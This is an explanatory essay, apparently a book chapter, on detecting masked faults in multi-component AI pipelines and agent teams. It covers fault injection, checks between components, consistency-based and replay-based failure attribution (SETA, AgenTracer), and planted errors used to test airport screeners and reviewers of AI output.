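Fault injection is the quickest way to estimate the recovery rate. The better extractor has to read about 5,000 invoices to produce 100 natural errors, whereas a program can corrupt 100 totals immediately. With 100 faults and a true recovery rate of 0.9, the estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. But the estimate applies only to the kind of fault the team injected. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations with 12 types of fault in tool responses. On average, the agents passed 92% of runs with tool execution faults but only 48% with data quality faults. A team that injected only execution faults would badly overestimate how well its agents handle wrong data.

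Weakening a component gradually can show whether compensation grows steadily with the damage or starts at a threshold. Removing the component completely can't show this. The company could blur the printed total a little, then more, and note when payments start to go wrong. It would have to blur only the total, because blurring the whole page would also damage the line items.

A second task can expose a fault without any damage to the system. If a spending forecast uses the extractor's totals directly, no checker corrects them, and one in five will be wrong. The €1,000 sign-off decision would still hide most of these errors.

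### Passing alone and failing in place

Testing each component by itself avoids masking, but the test inputs may differ from what the upstream component sends. A checker can do well on neatly typed line items and then fail on the garbled ones it receives from a scanner.

Nilayam and Nayak, who also measured edge sensitivity, have a condition for this that they call distribution faithfulness. A test of a component is faithful if

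*D*(*P*prod ‖ *P*eval) < δ

*P*prod is the distribution of the upstream component's outputs in real use, *P*eval is the distribution of test inputs, and δ is a tolerance the team chooses. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(*P*prod ÷ *P*eval) over real inputs. It is zero when the distributions match.

For example, suppose 30% of real inputs are garbled but only 1% of test inputs are. Then

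*D* = 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.99) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 0.78

If the checker correctly handles 99% of clean inputs and 60% of garbled inputs, it scores 98.6% in the test and 87.3% in use. If the test contained no garbled inputs, *D* would be infinite.

For System P, one of their two commercial assistants, Nilayam and Nayak calculated the average distance between each component's output and the expected output in the test data over 1,500 runs, on a scale where 0 means identical. The distance was 0.047 for the signal analysis, 0.347 for the planner, 0.646 for the rewriter, 0.696 for the composer and 0.900 for the discovery step, which retrieves information. This is an ordinary measure of error, so a large distance could come from a fault in either the component or the test data.

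In System P, the pattern of the gaps helped the team find the cause. The gaps were unusually large in the fields that listed retrieved text fragments, across discovery, the planner and the composer. Someone had raised the number of retrieved fragments from 10 to 20 without updating the expected outputs, which therefore covered at most half of what the system now retrieved. End-to-end tests had not detected the problem, and tests of the individual components would have made the components seem responsible for the lower scores. The team then regenerated the test data.

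The change from 10 to 20 probably explains only part of discovery's 0.900 gap, because expected outputs that covered half of the fragments would give a gap of about 0.5. Nilayam and Nayak also attribute the gap to a more general mismatch between discovery, which searches broadly, and the test data, which list only relevant fragments. Gaps for the updated data would have separated the two causes, but they don't report any.

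Even a faithful test becomes outdated when an upstream component changes, so Nilayam and Nayak suggest giving each link a *drift budget*, the smallest upstream change likely to alter the downstream output by more than its normal variation between runs. After editing a component's prompt, a team measures how much the component's outputs have changed on a fixed set of inputs, then retests each downstream component whose budget the change exceeds. This saves effort, but a link that absorbs upstream changes has a large budget, so the rule would skip some components that are hiding those changes.

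Some failures occur in the connection between components. Paul and Nandy describe a system in which rebuilding a search index changed the scaling of its document vectors. About 40% of the top results became irrelevant, and answer quality fell from 0.82 to 0.59 F1. Nobody noticed for eleven days because each component passed its own health checks.

A test can also leave out a person who works downstream of the component. In 2014, the US Government Accountability Office found that the Transportation Security Administration had evaluated automated body scanners without their operators. The scanner only marks a suspicious spot on an outline of a body, and an officer has to find out what is there. The agency therefore could not tell from the scanner's detection rate how many threats the checkpoint would stop.

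### Checks between components

A team can also continuously test outputs as they pass from one component to the next. These tests can catch a fault even if a later stage would have repaired it. Paul and Nandy measured how well different checks worked by building a six-component question-answering system and injecting 23 types of fault, with 100 trials for each.

| Check | What it examines | Result | Added delay |
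|---|---|---|---|
| Typed interface | Whether the data have the agreed type and format | 92% fewer failures from mismatched data | 5–15 ms per handover |
| Quality gate | For example, whether retrieved documents are similar enough to the query | Caught 73% of silent degradation | 120 ms per request (median) |
| Semantic validator | For example, whether a value is plausible or a reply answers the question | Caught 81% of wrong outputs with a valid format | 80–150 ms |

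Checking the format alone is not enough, because 22% of the 150 incidents in Paul and Nandy's collection involved outputs that were valid in format but wrong in meaning. A quality gate could have shortened the nine-day failure in which a company had changed its document model but not its query model. The average similarity between queries and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41, well below the 0.62 that Paul and Nandy's gate required.

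These catch rates may not carry over to other systems, because the injected faults were all of types the checks were designed to catch. The researchers also don't report a false alarm rate. A similarity score measures only resemblance, so a document about the wrong year's tax rules could pass. Contracts mined from fault-free runs also miss most wrong text, though they catch many wrong numbers.

A check that repairs what it finds can mask faults too, so it needs to log the original output.

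### SETA: blame from consistency checks

Once a team knows that something is wrong, it has to find the responsible component. Chowdhury and D'Souza designed SETA to find it without labels, using *metamorphic relations*, rules about how an output should respond to a known change in the input. They tried it on a railway vision system in which a detector finds objects near the track and passes some of them, such as speed signs, to specialised classifiers.

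SETA runs the system on a clear picture and again on a copy with, for example, artificial fog. The detector passes if every object it finds in the fog was also in its results for the clear picture, in nearly the same place and with the same label. A classifier passes if its answer stays the same. A run counts as a failure if any component breaks its rule. A component's failure contribution is then

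FC = failed runs in which the component broke its rule ÷ all failed runs

and its share of the blame, α, is its FC divided by the sum of all the components' FCs.

Suppose the detector breaks its rule on 30 of 100 foggy pictures, a classifier breaks its rule on 20, and 10 of those pictures are the same. That makes 40 failed runs, so the FCs are 0.75 and 0.5, and the shares of blame are 0.6 and 0.4. Counting all the broken rules gives the same shares (30 of 50 and 20 of 50) because the number of failed runs cancels out. So α measures only how often each component is inconsistent, not how much it contributes to wrong final results.

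This definition of failure helps find masked faults because SETA can count a detector's inconsistency even when the system's final output is correct. But SETA compares each component only with its own earlier output, so it misses any fault that stays the same. For example, it would miss the error if an extractor read the subtotal instead of the total on both the clear and the blurred copy of an invoice. If the extractor read the subtotal on the clear copy and, by luck, the correct total on the blurred one, SETA would count the correct reading as the fault.

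The detector's rules forbid new objects in the fog but allow missing ones, so a detector that finds nothing passes. SETA's algorithm does add a fault when a component runs on only one of the two pictures, but it assigns the fault to that component. If the detector misses a speed sign in the fog, the speed-sign classifier never runs, so the algorithm can assign the detector's fault to the classifier.

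Chowdhury and D'Souza checked the method on three image classifiers with known labels. Consistency came within two points of true accuracy for each:

| Classifier | Accuracy estimated by SETA | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 84.94% | 83.09% |
| VGG16 | 81.74% | 79.84% |
| Custom network | 81.33% | 80.00% |

SETA ranked the custom network worst, although VGG16 was very slightly less accurate, so close estimates don't guarantee the right ranking. This was also an easy case, because the classifiers work side by side and cannot pass errors to one another. For the railway system, Chowdhury and D'Souza had no labels to check whether SETA had identified the right components as faulty. They acknowledge that SETA finds correlations, not causes, and that its handwritten rules may be incomplete.

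### AgenTracer: the earliest correction that rescues a run

A more direct way to find a cause is to correct a step and see whether the result changes. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to failed runs by teams of language-model agents. They define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success.

To find this step, a language model that has the correct answer works through the failed run from the beginning. At each step, it proposes a small correction that doesn't give away the solution. After each correction, the agents redo the rest of the run, and the search stops when they succeed.

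In one example, a team of agents had to find which region sold the most infant formula in the first quarter of 2024, and answered incorrectly. The decisive error was at step 2, where an agent fetched a file with the wrong date, although a code error at step 6 looked like the cause. The wrong date became apparent only at step 11.

The agents may also succeed by luck when they redo a run. Suppose a failed run has a 40% chance of success if the agents try again. If the search replays each step once, it has a 1 − 0.6³ = 78% chance of stopping at one of the first three steps, even if all three were harmless. *ReplayRCA* (2026) guards against this by comparing each changed action with a replay of the original. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) lets the agent choose the step afresh and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Both need a replay that restores the original situation, including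 any hidden state in the software. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines which restored situations are suitable for such analysis.

Replays take a lot of compute, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues used more than 2,000 labelled runs to train a small model, AgenTracer-8B, to identify the decisive step from the log alone. On the handcrafted part of Who&When, a standard benchmark for this task, it found the right agent in 63.8% of runs but the right step in only 20.7%. Newer models are still unreliable. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found the right step in 27.6% of the same runs. The paper's own method had the best average over seven sets of runs, at 34.1%, but found the right step in only 24.4% of long programming runs.

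More than one component may also be responsible for a failure. When the extractor misreads a total and the checker fails to correct it, fixing either one would prevent the payment error, but the earliest-step rule attributes the failure only to the extractor. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore argues that a benchmark should record several annotators' views of the cause instead of a single responsible component.

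### What failed runs leave out

A decisive error is one whose correction would reverse a failure, so a successful run has none. AgenTracer therefore cannot report a fault that a later stage repaired. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) presents a newer method that needs no labels for individual steps, but it also looks for the decisive error only in failed runs. SETA can detect some masked faults, but only because it counts any inconsistency as a failure.

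Looking only at failures also distorts the blame. This table gives the expected results for 1,000 invoices with the weaker extractor, which misreads 200 of them whatever the recovery rate:

| Recovery rate | Wrong payments from misread totals | Wrong payments from totals the checker spoiled | Share due to the extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 140 | 8 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 8 | 71% |
| 0.99 | 2 | 8 | 20% |

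The better the checker compensates for faults in earlier stages, the more it appears to be the problem. At a recovery rate of 0.99, a team that correctly attributed every wrong payment would try to repair the checker.

AgenTracer's training data exclude masked faults too. Besides collecting real failures, Zhang, Wang and colleagues took successful runs, corrupted a step in each, and kept the corrupted version only if it failed. The corrupted runs that still succeeded were direct evidence of recovery, and counting them would have given a recovery rate for each kind of corruption.

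Even failed runs contain many masked faults. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs and found 381, of which 50 were decisive. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 205 (61.9%), while 104 (31.4%) persisted to the end. The remaining 22 were never repaired but did no harm. One example was a miscount of four search results as two, when no later decision depended on the number. A report that lists only one decisive error per run leaves out the repaired ones, about four per run.

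Qi and colleagues' method does track these errors before it chooses the decisive one. It looks for a statement that contradicts the task, an earlier result or the agent's own reasoning, and requires word-for-word quotations of both the statement and what it contradicts. It then checks whether a later step corrected the mistake and whether the correction took more than half of the run. Neither stage requires a failed run, so a team could apply both to successful runs, although Qi and colleagues tested them only on failures.

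Blocking could also let AgenTracer find masked faults. If the company reruns a successful payment with the checker switched off, a misread total makes the payment wrong. Correcting the total makes the payment right, so the misreading is now a decisive error that AgenTracer's search can find. None of these papers tests this combination, and a team would need to know which route to block.

### Planted errors for human checkers

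A person can't be switched off as easily, but a team can show them prepared errors. Airport officers who inspect X-ray images of luggage almost never see a real bomb, so their daily work reveals little about whether they would notice one. Airports routinely use *threat image projection*, software that inserts prerecorded images of weapons and explosives into the X-rays of real bags, records how many the officers detect, and gives them feedback. Under European Union rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must take extra training and pass a test before they resume screening.

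The average detection rate at one European airport was 88%. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 officers rate the realism of 600 of the images. They judged 34% unrealistic, for example because a weapon seemed to pass through a shoe or lay in plain view on a small purse. They found 8% of images unrealistic when the threat was inside a bag or suitcase, and 65% when the image showed loose items in a tray.

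Unrealistic threats should be easier to detect, so the 88% probably overstates how well officers would find real ones. But even if officers caught all the unrealistic images, which made up 34% of the total, they must have caught at least about 82% of the realistic ones (0.34 × 100% + 0.66 × 82% ≈ 88%). Real threats may be harder to detect than the realistic images. Planting images also improves detection, because people search better when targets are less rare. The rates are more reliable for comparing officers, since those who find more planted threats also do better in a separate certification test.

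Planted items help only if someone collects and analyses the results. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) found that US airports had sent the TSA incomplete data every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software, and that the agency had not analysed the data nationally. When the TSA did this in 2017, it concluded that the planted images keep officers alert but are of little use for designing training, because the software inserts them at random. The TSA also ran undercover tests in which people carried prohibited items through checkpoints, and in 2015 it decided that earlier pass rates from one of these programmes were probably too high.

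Planting errors can also test people who check AI output. Monash University's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers saw an unfairly harsh grade. They were less likely to correct it if they believed an AI system, rather than a person, had given it. A school that planted only errors labelled as human would therefore overestimate how many AI errors its teachers catch. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* reports on a study of 450 nursing students and 12 nurses. The researchers recommend testing people with good, mediocre and poor AI output.

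Planted errors also make records of corrections easier to interpret. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* points out that a low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything or that the AI is accurate. Suppose reviewers override 4% of a model's outputs, are right each time, and catch 80% of planted errors. If real errors are equally easy to catch, the model is wrong in 0.04 ÷ 0.8 = 5% of cases. If the planted errors were easier to catch and reviewers catch only half of real errors, the model is wrong in 0.04 ÷ 0.5 = 8% of cases.

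### An order of testing for a team with few labels

A common recommendation is to begin at the end. *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*, a guide for developers, advises measuring whether the agent achieves the user's goal and then examining individual steps in the workflows that fail most often. This is sensible when users are already complaining, but it directs attention away from workflows in which a later step hides the fault. A team that wants to find hidden faults could proceed like this:

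1. **Save every component's output before anything changes it, and log all corrections.** This needs no labels, and the later tests depend on it. The evidence comes from individual cases, such as the memory chips whose corrected errors left no record.

2. **Add checks on format, range and consistency.** Experiments with injected faults support this step, mostly for structured data. How many false alarms a team should accept is a matter of judgement.

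3. **Label about 50 outputs of the component that the team trusts least.** The team should draw them at random from real use and include cases with correct final results. The sample-size calculation supports this for large differences such as 20% against 2%. If all 50 are correct, the true error rate could still be almost 6%. Which component to label first is a judgement, though a large number of logged corrections is a good reason to choose it.

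4. **Run the same cases with the suspected compensating route blocked.** This step has strong experimental support. Blocking exposed compensation in vision-language models and language models, and agent teams failed once a fault reached their second route as well. The choice of route depends on how well the team understands its system.

5. **Inject silent faults to estimate the recovery rate.** Many experiments show that the rate varies with the type of fault, so the team should copy faults from its own logs. If a person does the checking, planted errors serve the same purpose. Airports provide long experience with them, but their detection rates are probably too optimistic.

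6. **Try correct outputs before paying for a repair, and retest the whole system afterwards.** The captioning and street-scene experiments support this, because improving an earlier component sometimes made the final result worse.

The order of the steps is a judgement based mainly on cost, since none of these studies compares different orders. A team that is about to replace a component should do the sixth step first.
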